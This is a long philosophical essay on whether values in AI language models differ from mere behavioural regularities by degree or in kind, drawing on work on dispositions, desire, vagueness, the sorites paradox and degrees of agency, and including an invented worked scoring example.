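# Whether the difference between values and behavioral regularities in AI is graded or sharp

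## What would make the difference between a value and a mere regularity graded or sharp?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which words are likely to come next. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have many stable tendencies. They format their answers in habitual ways, refuse certain requests, and favor some outcomes over others when a user asks them to choose. People describe some of these tendencies as the model's values and others as quirks of style, but what separates a value from a quirk is not obvious. The difference could be a matter of degree, it could be a difference in kind with a principled line between the two, or it could depend on which description of the model best explains its behavior. The answer matters to AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, because many arguments in that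 field depend on what models want.

Models get their tendencies from training. Developers first adjust a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts a very large body of text well. They then adjust the parameters further so that it more often gives answers that human raters or automated graders score highly. Developers don't write most of the resulting tendencies in as rules, and some surprise them.

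### Dispositions, desires and values

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. A glass that nobody ever strikes is still fragile, because it would shatter if someone struck it. People have dispositions too. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis places the fragile thing alongside the irascible man, who would become angry if someone provoked him.

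On the simplest definition, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C held. Lewis and others rejected this definition because something can interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of a glass in protective packing, which would survive a blow although it seems as fragile as before. Defenders of the definition answer that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing around it. Language models raise the same choice. Suppose a model usually closes with a summary, but leaves it out when a user tells it to. Perhaps the model still has the disposition to summarize but the instruction keeps it from showing, or perhaps the model was only ever disposed to summarize in the absence of such an instruction. Dispositions can also be compared, since one glass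 can be more disposed to break than another.

A mere regularity is a stable pattern in a model's behavior that does not amount to valuing anything. It is still a disposition, so calling something a disposition does not settle whether it is a value.

Desire illustrates the difficulty. Philosophers group desires with wishes, cravings and purposes as pro-attitudes, or favorable attitudes toward a thing or an outcome. A person who wants tea will typically make some, find the thought of it pleasant and keep returning to that thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory treats only the first of these effects as essential. On this theory, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Tics are a problem for this theory. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, so the theory implies that she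 desires to stutter. Many philosophers prefer a stricter version, on which someone who desires an outcome is disposed to take whatever actions she believes are likely to produce it. This version does not imply that the woman desires to stutter, because she does not look for ways to do so. Even the stricter version has a counterexample, from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault may become disposed to serve that way out of nerves, even though he does not want to double-fault.

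A preference is comparative, so someone can prefer one outcome to another while wanting neither.

A value is a lasting pro-attitude that guides choice across situations. A craving for tea ends when the tea is drunk, whereas a person who values friendship will still favor it next year, in choices she has not yet faced. The question at issue is what more a value requires. Valuing something does at least seem to differ from judging it valuable. In *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, Kubala (2017) borrows Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of a reader who judges the Icelandic sagas valuable without the emotional and motivational investment that would amount to valuing them.

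Philosophers also disagree about what it is to value something. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, distinguish two conceptions. On the surface-account, to value something is to have the characteristic dispositions toward it "to a sufficient degree", including dispositions of behavior, emotion and deliberation. On the layer-account, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable, and the dispositions are only effects of that state and evidence for it. Their test case is Barak, who was a devoted partner to Abby for years and then falls into a serious depression. He stops working through tensions with her, hardly reacts to her ups and downs, and gives her needs no special weight when he decides what to do. Asked whether he values the partnership, he would sincerely say yes. The surface-account implies that he no longer values it once he has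 lost enough of the dispositions, whereas on the layer-account he may still value it. Language models raise the reverse problem, since a model can show several of the relevant dispositions while nobody knows whether any state inside it represents anything as valuable.

### Three cases

The first case is a model that ends every answer with a summary, even when the answer is only that Paris is the capital of France. Nothing else in the model's behavior involves summaries. It does not recommend them to people who ask for writing advice, and it gives up nothing to provide one. This is clearly a mere regularity, like the stutter. On the simplest action-based theory of desire, the model would count as desiring summaries, which is a reason to doubt the theory.

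In the second case, researchers ask a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a shelter saving ten dogs or a stranger receiving some money. They repeat the questions many times, varying the wording and order, and fit a single ranking of outcomes to the answers, called an elicited preference. Outcomes that spare animals rank near the top. Whether this model values animal welfare is contested. Its choices are orderly and concern something that people value. But all the evidence consists of answers to questions, and a model that has learned from a great deal of human writing might reproduce the answers of people who care about animals without caring about them in any real sense.

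The third case is a person committed to animal welfare. She gave up meat years ago, gives money to a sanctuary, and stopped buying a brand of eggs when she found out how the farm kept its hens. Cruelty upsets her, and she thinks it should. When friends press her, she reconsiders some details but keeps the commitment. She clearly has values, and any account that implies otherwise is wrong.

### The marks of valuing

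A mark of valuing is a feature that counts toward a disposition's being a value. Philosophers have proposed many. Samuel Scheffler, whose account Kubala examines, sets four conditions on valuing something for its own sake: a belief that it is good, a susceptibility to various emotions about it, a tendency to experience those emotions as appropriate, and a disposition to treat considerations about it as reasons for action. Whether a language model has emotions is a large question of its own, and the following marks can be stated without settling it:

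- stability: the disposition persists across wordings, settings and time;
- guiding action: it shapes what the agent does as well as what the agent reports;
- response to reasons: the agent treats relevant facts as reasons and adjusts when the facts change;
- fit with other attitudes: it coheres with the agent's other beliefs, desires and commitments;
- endorsement on reflection: the agent stands by it after thinking it over;
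- the right history: it came about in a suitable way, for instance through a certain kind of learning.

The mark of history, unlike the others, concerns the past, but it has a counterpart in theories of desire. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold that a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions, even if it doesn't produce them on a given occasion. Timothy Schroeder, building on work by Fred Dretske, holds that an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive learning from reward. On theories like these, two systems that behave alike today could differ in what they desire.

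Philosophers disagree about which marks of valuing are necessary. Kubala argues against Scheffler's first condition, belief, with the example of Rafael, who thinks professional sport is worthless but spends the 2008 European football championship in Munich. He follows the matches, reads about the German players, suffers when Germany loses the final to Spain, and finds his disappointment fitting. He would still deny that football is a worthy pursuit. Kubala concludes that Rafael can value football without believing it valuable. An objector could reply that Rafael values the excitement of the tournament rather than football, and Kubala suggests checking whether his interest lasts after the tournament ends. Stability is then evidence of what a person values, as well as of whether he values anything.

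### Four things that "graded" can mean

Someone who calls the difference between values and mere regularities graded could mean several different things, some of which could be true while others are false.

One claim is that the word "value" is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The stock example of a vague term is "bald". Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but Varzi (2003) points out in *Vagueness* that neither the concept nor the way people use it fixes an exact number of hairs as the boundary. "Values animal welfare" may be vague in the same way, and it would be odd if a phrase of ordinary English were not.

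A stronger claim, the degree view, is that valuing itself comes in amounts, as wealth and weight do. On this view, a disposition can be more or less of a value, and there is no point at which it becomes one outright. This does not follow from the fact that something underlying valuing comes in amounts. A candidate who takes 60 percent of the votes is no more elected than one who takes 51. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) describes baldness as a categorical property with a graded basis. Hairs vary in number, length and thickness, while baldness is present, absent or somewhere in the gray area. The surface account of valuing has a similar structure, since the dispositions vary in strength and the agent has the value if they are strong enough.

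A property can also come in amounts without having gray areas. Schwitzgebel gives the example of money. A person can have a lot or very little, but there is a sharp difference between having one cent and having none, apart from odd cases such as a last dollar on its way to a creditor. We may therefore be unable to tell from the word for a mental property whether it comes in amounts. Lee similarly argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that whether conscious experience comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, although most of the theories entail that it does. Whether valuing comes in degrees probably also depends on which theory of valuing is correct.

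The difference could also have several dimensions and no single scale. Two reddish patches can differ in hue, brightness and saturation, and there may be no answer to which is redder. Valuing seems to have at least as many dimensions. On the surface-account as Jahn and Beck describe it, an agent can fall short by having too few of the characteristic dispositions, by lacking a whole class of them (all the emotional ones, for example), or by having them only weakly. One model might rank animals highly however the question is worded but never act on the ranking, while another acts to protect animals in some tasks but answers inconsistently when asked about them. Each has something the other lacks, and it does not follow that either is closer to valuing animals, or that they are equally close.

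Finally, "graded" can mean that in some cases there is no fact of the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness separates cases that a particular method leaves unsettled from cases that no inquiry could settle. If a bathroom scale is too imprecise to show whether a suitcase exceeds an airline's limit, a better scale can settle the question. But if someone cuts off one head of a two-headed man, examining the body further won't settle whether the man was decapitated. We can't yet say that the model that ranks animals highly is a case of the second kind, because researchers have only asked it questions, and other tests might show that it clearly values animals or clearly does not. There could also be no fact of the matter for a different reason. Two attributions of values might explain a model's behavior equally well, and on some views inspired by Daniel Dennett's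 intentional stance (the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent), nothing beyond how well they explain the behavior could decide between them.

### Two things that "sharp" can mean

"Sharp" is also ambiguous. It can mean that two things differ in kind, so that one has an important feature the other lacks, rather than just more of what both have. It can also mean that there is an exact point where one ends and the other begins. People often confuse these two meanings, and water is an example of why they should be kept separate.

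As a glass of water cools, its temperature falls smoothly and the water stays liquid until near zero degrees Celsius, when it turns to ice. Schwitzgebel notes that many of its properties then change together, so that a person can, for example, cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. A continuous change in temperature thus leads to an abrupt difference in kind. But a difference in kind can still have borderline cases, because the water takes time to freeze and close inspection would show intermediate states that are neither plainly liquid nor plainly solid.

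An exact point without a difference in kind is just as common. In an exam with a pass mark of 50, there is no doubt about which scripts pass, although the script with 49 points is hardly any worse than the script with 50. The examiners had to put the line somewhere. All four combinations occur:

| | Exact point of change | No exact point of change |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in kind | a hydrogen electron in its lowest orbital, and one in a higher orbital | liquid water and ice |
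| No difference in kind | the quality of exam scripts just above and just below the pass mark | a thinning head of hair and a bald one |

The cutoff view holds that some condition separates values from mere regularities in kind, for a reason that is not arbitrary. It belongs in the upper row of the table but not necessarily in the left-hand column, which limits what borderline cases can prove. In a later essay, *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel claims that nearly every property with a complex physical or functional basis allows borderline cases, including happiness, being a democracy and wearing a shoe. If he is right, valuing almost certainly has them on every naturalistic theory of it, and finding one does not by itself refute the cutoff view. A sudden jump on a single test would not be enough to establish the view either. Freezing is a striking change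 because hardness, shape and much else change at the same time, whereas a single score that jumps while everything else stays the same looks more like an arbitrary pass mark.

### The sorites paradox

An old argument seems to show that where there is no exact point there can be no difference at all. The sorites paradox takes its name from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap, and historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets it out, the argument runs:

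1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not.
3. If two grains do not make a heap, then three grains do not.
4. The same holds at every further step, up to: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, then a million grains do not.
5. Therefore a million grains of wheat do not make a heap.

Each premise looks true, because a single grain seems too little to turn a non-heap into a heap. Each step uses only a basic rule of logic, which infers "B" from "A" and "if A then B", yet the conclusion is false. The argument works equally well backward. If a million grains make a heap, and taking one grain away never destroys a heap, then a single grain makes a heap.

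A sorites argument needs a series of cases ordered along a dimension that decides whether a word applies, such as the number of grains for "heap". Neighboring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must clearly apply at one end of the series and clearly fail to apply at the other. Baldness, height and age meet these conditions. Valuing may meet them too, and since training changes a model through a long series of small adjustments, someone could try to run the argument over the history of a single model.

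Few philosophers accept the conclusion. Most think the argument has a flaw, but they disagree about what it is. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists three of the most popular theories.

According to the epistemic theory, one of the premises is false. There is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, but nobody can find out what it is, so vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Timothy Williamson, one of the theory's best-known defenders, holds that the way speakers are disposed to use the word "heap" fixes the line, in a manner too complicated for anyone to trace. He also explains why looking harder would not help. Suppose someone correctly calls a man bald, but one more hair would put him over the line. She would have said the same of a man with that extra hair and been wrong, so she was right by luck and did not know. The theory has the advantage of leaving ordinary logic untouched,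 but its own defenders concede that it is very hard to believe. Critics add that it explains one mystery by others, since the line is unknowable and depends in an unknowable way on patterns of use that nobody could fully know.

Supervaluationism, the second theory, starts from the idea that speakers have never decided exactly where heaps begin. There are many acceptable ways to draw the line, and a sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "A million grains make a heap" is true on all of them. For a borderline pile, "this is a heap" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. The sorites argument fails because some of its premises, those about borderline cases, are neither true nor false.

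Supervaluationism has some odd logical consequences. Every acceptable way of drawing the line puts it at some number of grains, so the sentence "there is a number at which heaps begin" is true. But the number differs from one way to the next, so there is no number of which it is true that heaps begin there. Similarly, "this pile is a heap or it is not" is true of a borderline pile even though neither half of the sentence is true. Supervaluationists think this correctly describes a word whose boundary is undecided, but to their critics it seems to bring back an exact line under another name.

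The third theory replaces the two values true and false with degrees of truth, which run from 0 to 1. In a common version, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a sentence of the form "if A then B" is wholly true when B is at least as true as A, and otherwise loses exactly as much truth as there is between A and B:

truth of "if A then B" = 1 − (truth of A − truth of B).

Suppose "this many grains do not make a heap" has degree 1 for one grain and loses a millionth of its truth with each grain added. Every conditional premise then has degree 0.999999, which is so close to complete truth that people naturally accept it. But the losses add up, and after 999,999 steps the conclusion has a degree of only 0.000001. Degree theorists disagree about how to label the fault. On one view, an argument must start from wholly true premises to establish anything, so the reasoning is in order but the premises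 fall slightly short. Kenton Machina proposed instead that the conclusion of a good argument is never less true than its least true premise. By that standard even a single step can fail, since a step from a sentence of degree 0.5 and a conditional of degree 0.999999 yields a conclusion of degree 0.499999.

The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Sorites Paradox* lists several objections to degrees of truth. It is unclear what a degree of truth is, and nothing seems to justify assigning a sentence one number rather than a slightly different one. A single scale also requires that any two sentences be comparable in truth, which is doubtful for words with several dimensions, such as "red". A further worry, which also affects supervaluationism, is that the gray area itself has blurred edges. If it is unclear where heaps begin, it is also unclear where piles stop being clear cases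 and become borderline ones, so a theory that gives the gray area exact boundaries replaces one sharp line with two.

Suppose the model that ranks animals highly is a borderline case of valuing them. On the epistemic theory, it either values them or does not, but no amount of testing will ever show which. A supervaluationist can also assert that it either values them or does not, but will add that neither alternative is true. A degree theorist holds that the sentence "this model values animals" is true to some intermediate degree. This sounds like the degree view, but it is a theory about sentences, whereas the degree view is about valuing itself. Someone who believes that valuing comes in amounts can still hold that every precise statement about how much a model values something is simply true or false, just as "Ann has more than a hundred dollars" is simply true or false even though money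 comes in amounts.

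## Can a disposition be more or less of a value?

The woman who is committed to animal welfare has every mark of valuing, while the model that ends each answer with a summary has at most one, stability. Two views describe what lies between such cases. On the cluster view, valuing consists in having enough of the marks, and no single mark is necessary. On the degree view, valuing itself comes in degrees. It is easy to hold both views, because most of the marks come in degrees, but a cluster theorist could instead say that a disposition with enough of the marks is simply a value, and that further marks don't make it more of one.

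### Valuing as a syndrome

Samuel Scheffler's essay *Valuing* (2010) is an obvious model for the cluster view and the source of the four conditions that Kubala disputes. Scheffler describes valuing as a "complex syndrome" of connected attitudes and dispositions. Kubala's example is an opera lover who thinks opera is worthwhile, feels ecstatic at a great finale, considers that feeling fitting, and gives opera some priority in her plans.

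It is unclear whether someone can value a thing without meeting all four conditions in Scheffler's syndrome. A doctor may diagnose a medical syndrome in a patient who lacks some of the symptoms, but Kubala takes all four conditions to be necessary. In a Tanner Lecture, however, Scheffler (2024) writes that valuing "normally involves" the emotions, the sense that they are merited and the treatment of certain considerations as reasons, which suggests that an unusual case could lack one of them. In the 3:AM interview *Death, Afterlife, Justice and Value*, he lists the belief, the emotions and the reasons but leaves out the sense that the emotions are merited.

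If all four conditions are necessary, a disposition that lacks one of them is not a value, however strong the others are, and the account is not a cluster view. If the conditions are only typical of values, a disposition can lack one and still be a value. Either reading allows for degrees, since two people who meet every condition can differ in how strongly they feel and how much weight they give to the reasons.

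Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who studies well-being, puts more emphasis on how the elements fit together. On her theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfills her values. Tiberius thinks of values as patterns, and according to a profile by the APA Committee on the Status of Women, she explains even reasons and obligations through stable patterns in people's sentiments. She told the University of Minnesota Alumni Association that in the best case of valuing, a person's desires, emotions and judgments are in harmony. Someone who values her marriage in this way wants it to continue, and her feelings and considered opinion agree with that desire.

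A review of Tiberius's book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a person who judges something valuable but has little desire to pursue it and would hardly regret its failure. Tiberius thinks one could reasonably ask whether, and to what extent, this person values the thing. "To what extent" suggests that valuing comes in degrees. But the review notes that Tiberius also takes such conflicts to show that people achieve their aims better when their emotions, desires and judgments are more integrated. On that reading, the person is committed to the thing but might not live up to that commitment.

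Low integration could mean that someone values a thing less, or that she values it fully but is less able to pursue it. DeYoung and Tiberius (2022), in *Value Fulfillment from a Cybernetic Perspective*, seem to favor the second reading when they define well-being as the fulfillment of "psychologically integrated values". If integration were part of what makes something a value, "psychologically integrated" would be redundant. The same ambiguity arises for a language model that praises animal welfare and then ignores it in a task. Its concern for animals might be weak, or other tendencies, such as a habit of doing exactly what the user asked, might keep it from acting on that concern.

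### Attitudes as patterns of dispositions

The most general theory of this kind is Eric Schwitzgebel's. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), he proposes that to have an attitude is, primarily, to have dispositions that match a stereotype for that attitude, to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. A stereotype is a cluster of properties that people would regard as characteristic, some central and others peripheral. A person who values her marriage is disposed to say so, to spend time working through tensions without resenting it, to compromise her career for the marriage, and to be alarmed if her spouse's attitude seems to change. As on the surface account, feelings and thoughts count as well as actions. Lapses can be excused, so if a foul mood makes her ignore her spouse for an evening, that does not count against her valuing the marriage.

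Schwitzgebel compares attitudes to personality traits. An extravert enjoys parties, talks a lot and takes the lead in social groups, and being an extravert seems to be just a matter of fitting this description well enough. Few people fit it perfectly. If valuing works the same way, partial matches should be common too.

Schwitzgebel's main example of a partial match is Alfred, a manager who owes his career partly to an older colleague, Bertie, who was forced to retire early. Alfred tells his wife that he is grateful, and means it. He would feel and act grateful if Bertie turned up looking rumpled and insecure, but would resent him if he turned up looking sleek and confident. Alfred has both dispositions at once, even while he is busy with a client and not thinking about Bertie. Schwitzgebel's answer to whether Alfred is grateful is "kind of". A plain yes or a plain no would mislead, and the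 best way to describe Alfred is to spell out how he would react in various circumstances. According to Schwitzgebel, that description leaves nothing more to find out about whether Alfred is grateful.

Many philosophers think that a further question would remain. Like the layer-account of valuing, they take an attitude to be a representation stored in the mind, and Alfred's mixed reactions don't settle what he has stored. Schwitzgebel thinks his theory is better for not raising this question. Moore and Botterill (2023) dispute this in *Why Beliefs Are Not Dispositional Stereotypes*. A defender of stored representations can also accept that "kind of" is a good answer. Perhaps Alfred has stored two conflicting assessments of Bertie, and the circumstances determine which one takes effect. There would then be precise facts about what is in Alfred's mind, although neither "grateful" nor "ungrateful"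 would sum them up. In-between cases therefore show that a yes-or-no answer can mislead, but not that attitudes are only dispositions.

Schwitzgebel also argues that having a value doesn't depend on what lies beneath the dispositions. He imagines aliens who show every sign of valuing the metal molybdenum over gold. They trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan ways to get more, and praise each other's trades. When they succeed they feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders, and they enjoy picturing their return home with a full cargo. Nobody knows anything about their biology. Schwitzgebel thinks most people would say the aliens value molybdenum more than gold, and would be right whatever turned out to be inside them. If so, a language model's unfamiliar internal structure doesn't prevent it from having values. But Schwitzgebel stipulates that the aliens have feelings, and the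 example would be much less persuasive if they didn't.

On this theory, values may shade into desires and beliefs as well as into mere regularities. Schwitzgebel once had a neighbor, whom he calls Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck and went to a community college because he could not afford a four-year one. Suppose Ethan's choices and feelings generally followed this pattern. It would then be about equally accurate to say that he values the truck more than the education, wants it more, or believes it is more important, because the stereotypes for these attitudes share most of their dispositions.

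### In-between cases among language models

Schwitzgebel applied his theory to language models in a later paper, *Superficialism About Belief*. He thinks that belief in the full sense involves conscious experience, such as a feeling of surprise when things turn out otherwise. Since nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences, he introduces a substitute, which he writes as "belief" with an asterisk and which requires only the right behavior and the right connections between internal states. A model has the starred belief that Paris is the capital of France if it meets roughly these conditions:

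- it consistently gives this answer when someone asks;
- it frequently relies on the fact when the fact is relevant to another question;
- it rarely denies it or professes ignorance;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it;
- it keeps these dispositions unless it receives new evidence.

Nearly every condition contains a word such as "frequently" or "rarely", so a model can meet the conditions more or less well. Schwitzgebel considers this imprecision an advantage. He does not expect any exact criterion to work, and recommends attributing a starred belief whenever the match is good enough for one's purpose.

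In early 2025 he found that models met the conditions when asked about common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes declined to choose until he pressed it. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt. Developers have since replaced both models, so these results illustrate how to apply the test but are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

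A similar test for values is easy to construct, although Schwitzgebel does not offer one. A model would have a starred value for animal welfare if it consistently favored animals when asked, often gave weight to their interests in tasks where nobody had mentioned them, rarely took the opposite side, and changed this behavior only for good reasons. The question about waffles is close to such a test, since it is about a preference rather than a fact.

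The step from the starred attitude to the real one is probably larger for values than for beliefs. Schwitzgebel holds that an entity with no conscious experience could be at best an in-between believer, because it would match one important part of the stereotype, behavior, but depart sharply from another, experience. Emotions are a larger part of the stereotype for valuing a marriage than for believing that Paris is the capital of France. On his theory, a model that behaved exactly like someone who values animals but had no experiences would therefore be an in-between case, and perhaps not very close to valuing them. Readers who think valuing needs no experience can drop that part of the stereotype, and Schwitzgebel himself doesn't strongly object to a purely behavioral account of belief.

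At the other extreme is what he calls a wraith of an attitude. A student may repeat a sentence from Kant with a feeling of approval but little understanding. She has some of the dispositions that go with believing it, but too few to count as a belief. A model that writes "I value honesty" in one conversation, with no other sign of caring about honesty, may have even less, because it may not feel approval either.

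Shevlin (2026), in *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality*, also recommends giving up the yes-or-no question. He suggests placing a language model's belief-like and desire-like states along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with others in reasoning, and how much emotion it carries. Human beliefs already vary in these ways. Patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative but do not work out who did it or why, and the philosopher Andy Egan has proposed that their state is halfway between believing and imagining. Shevlin notes that much of what a language model comes to believe in a conversation disappears when the conversation ends. This matters even more for values, because a preference that a model forms in one conversation and then loses is more like a craving than a value.

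### Degrees of agency

Researchers have also described AI agency, the capacity to pursue goals, as a matter of degree. In an early example, *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked what would make an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, pursue its own goals. He answered with six traits rather than a definition. Such a system understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world; considers many possible plans, including long ones; chooses among them by the value of their outcomes; takes account of effects far away or far in the future; is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best; and adapts its plans as circumstances change. Ngo stressed that each trait is a spectrum and offered the list as a starting point.

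Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, develops the idea further. He distinguishes five dimensions of agency:

- goal-directedness: the system seeks out certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them against disturbance;
- autonomy: it starts acting without anyone prompting it, and relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in;
- efficacy: it affects the world without needing someone else to act for it;
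- planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period;
- intentionality: it acts for reasons, which Dung takes to involve having beliefs and being able to reflect on its reasons.

A system's agency is then a profile of five scores. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, scores low on efficacy and high on everything else. Bacteria have at least a little of the first three but none of the last two. According to Dung, a chatbot that waits for a prompt and returns only text has no autonomy or efficacy. Dung wrote this before language models commonly ran programs and worked through long tasks by themselves, and current agents would score higher on both.

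Dung compares systems on each of the five dimensions separately instead of combining the scores into one. He counts one system as having more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system is ahead on a different dimension, he would report only where each one is ahead. This gives a partial ordering, in which some pairs of systems are unranked. He also requires an agent to have some goal-directedness, so a robot that picks its movements at random is not an agent, even if it is active and affects its surroundings.

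### A worked example

Dung's rule for comparing agents can be applied to values. The dispositions and numbers in this example are invented. Dispositions A and B recall the two models compared earlier: A is a steady ranking of animals that rarely affects action, and B is a tendency to protect animals in practice that goes with inconsistent answers. Disposition C is a slight tendency to recommend green tea. Each has a score from 0 to 1 on four of the marks of valuing:

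| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Guiding action | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Response to reasons | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Fit with other attitudes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total with equal weights of 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Total with weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

A disposition's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its mark. With equal weights, B is more of a value than A. If stability gets a weight of 0.4 and the other marks get 0.2 each, A is more of a value than B. A's total with these weights is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.58. If the other three marks share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when the weight of stability passes about 0.32.

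The weights matter just as much to a cluster theorist who wants a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a disposition counts as a value if its total is at least 0.53. B is then a value and A is not if the weights are equal, but extra weight on stability reverses both results.

The ranking under equal weights depends on how researchers happened to construct the scales, so equal weights are not neutral. If a stricter scale for guiding action halved every score on that mark, the equally weighted totals would be 0.475 for A and 0.45 for B. A would move ahead of B even though neither model had changed.

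C ranks last under any positive weighting of the marks because it scores lower than A and B on every one. Rescaling the marks doesn't change this, as long as higher scores stay higher. The judgment that C is less of a value than A or B is therefore much more secure than any judgment about how A and B compare. In general, the marks support a partial ordering of dispositions more securely than a single scale from mere regularity to value.

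### Are the weights arbitrary?

Critics of the degree view can use the example against it. If nobody can justify the weights that determine which of two dispositions is more of a value, then perhaps there is no such thing as the degree to which something is a value.

One reply is to drop the weights and accept a partial ordering, which leaves many comparisons without an answer. If scores on the different marks were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen dispositions would be ahead on all four marks only one time in eight, and on all six of the marks introduced earlier only one time in thirty-two. Researchers who want to rank models or measure goal-directedness will often need more than a partial ordering.

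Another reply is that more than one choice of weights can be justified. Schwitzgebel allows that people emphasize different parts of a stereotype depending on their interests. A company that lets a model order supplies for a farm has good reason to care most about what the model does, whereas a psychologist studying how it answers surveys may care most about stability. On this view, both can be right even if they disagree about which disposition is more of a value. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks that what a model values should not depend on who is asking.

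A compromise between the two replies is to follow the supervaluationist treatment of vague words and count a comparison as true only if it holds on every reasonable weighting. A weighting that gives 99 percent of the weight to fit, for example, is plainly unreasonable. If there were good reasons never to give stability more than 0.3 and to divide the rest equally among the other marks, B would be ahead of A on every acceptable weighting. Arguments about the weights can therefore settle some comparisons without determining exact weights. The degree view needs enough of these comparisons to have answers, though not a precise scale, and so far nobody has given reasons that would narrow the weights very far.

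### Is a cluster more than a list?

Someone could draw up a cluster of marks for anything. The marks could be blue, heavier than a kilogram and made on a Tuesday. That list allows partial matches and in-between cases, but it does not pick out anything worth naming. The objection is that the marks of valuing are also only a list if nothing keeps them together.

Richard Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters explains what could make the difference. Boyd developed it in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) and later papers, with biological species as a leading example. Tigers usually have stripes, four legs and a taste for meat, but a tiger can lose a leg or be born without stripes. Tigers are still a real kind because these properties occur together for a reason. Tigers interbreed and develop in similar ways, which keeps the properties together across generations, somewhat as the body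 keeps its temperature steady. In other cases the properties support each other directly, so a thing that has some of them is more likely to have the rest. Because the mechanisms are imperfect, there will be borderline cases, and Boyd thought that no better definition would get rid of them.

A family resemblance is looser than a homeostatic cluster. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is games. Chess has a winner, patience has only one player, and a child throwing a ball against a wall follows hardly any rules. Games have overlapping similarities, as members of a family do, but no feature runs through all of them, and no mechanism needs to hold the features together. So knowing some features of a game is a poor guide to the others, whereas in a homeostatic cluster a zoologist can predict an animal's diet from its stripes.

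In people, the features of valuing plausibly form the kind of cluster Boyd describes. According to Kubala, Scheffler holds that believing something is valuable helps explain why a person experiences her emotions about it as appropriate. Schwitzgebel describes a social mechanism in which people shape themselves to fit the stereotypes they know, and others ask for an explanation when they deviate. If the woman committed to animal welfare ordered veal, her friends would want to know why, and she probably would too.

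Language models lack most of this, although a different mechanism might have a similar effect. Human writing describes people in whom the marks occur together, so a model that learns to produce such writing might acquire them together. But developers also train models on separate collections of questions and tasks, which could make a model's stated opinions stable without affecting its actions. Only experiments can show whether the marks occur together in real models. If they do, the partial ordering will also leave fewer pairs of dispositions unranked, because a disposition that scores higher on one mark will tend to score higher on the others.

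The same marks, held together by a different mechanism, might still not amount to the same thing. Shevlin draws a comparison with vision. The light-sensitive cells in vertebrate eyes work differently from those in insect eyes, so a biologist studying vertebrate vision would treat the vertebrate cells as essential, while one studying vision in all animals would look for something more abstract that both have in common. Similarly, whether a model's cluster counts as valuing may depend on whether we are studying human valuing or valuing in general.

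Schwitzgebel answers the objection differently, because he doubts that even human attitudes have a single underlying cause. Timothy Schroeder had criticized "messy" theories of desire for neglecting what science can tell us about how the dispositions are connected. Schwitzgebel replies that science has not yet produced better categories, and he suspects that it will find several mismatched structures behind each ordinary word for an attitude. The words are still useful because people care about how others will act and feel. This is a good defense of using the word "value" for a loose cluster of marks, but it gives no reason to expect the rest of the marks when only some are present, and people ask about a model's values in large part to form such expectations. If the marks do not occur together in models, a researcher who has tested only a model's answers should report only that the answers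 are stable, not that the model will act accordingly.

### Could an essential mark be missing?

The remaining objection is that a disposition should not count as a value if it lacks an essential mark, however many others it has. Suppose disposition D scores 1 on stability, response to reasons and fit with other attitudes, but 0 on guiding action, so it has no influence on anything the model does. With equal weights its total is 0.75, well above those of A and B. Yet it seems wrong to call D more of a value than a disposition that affects what happens to animals.

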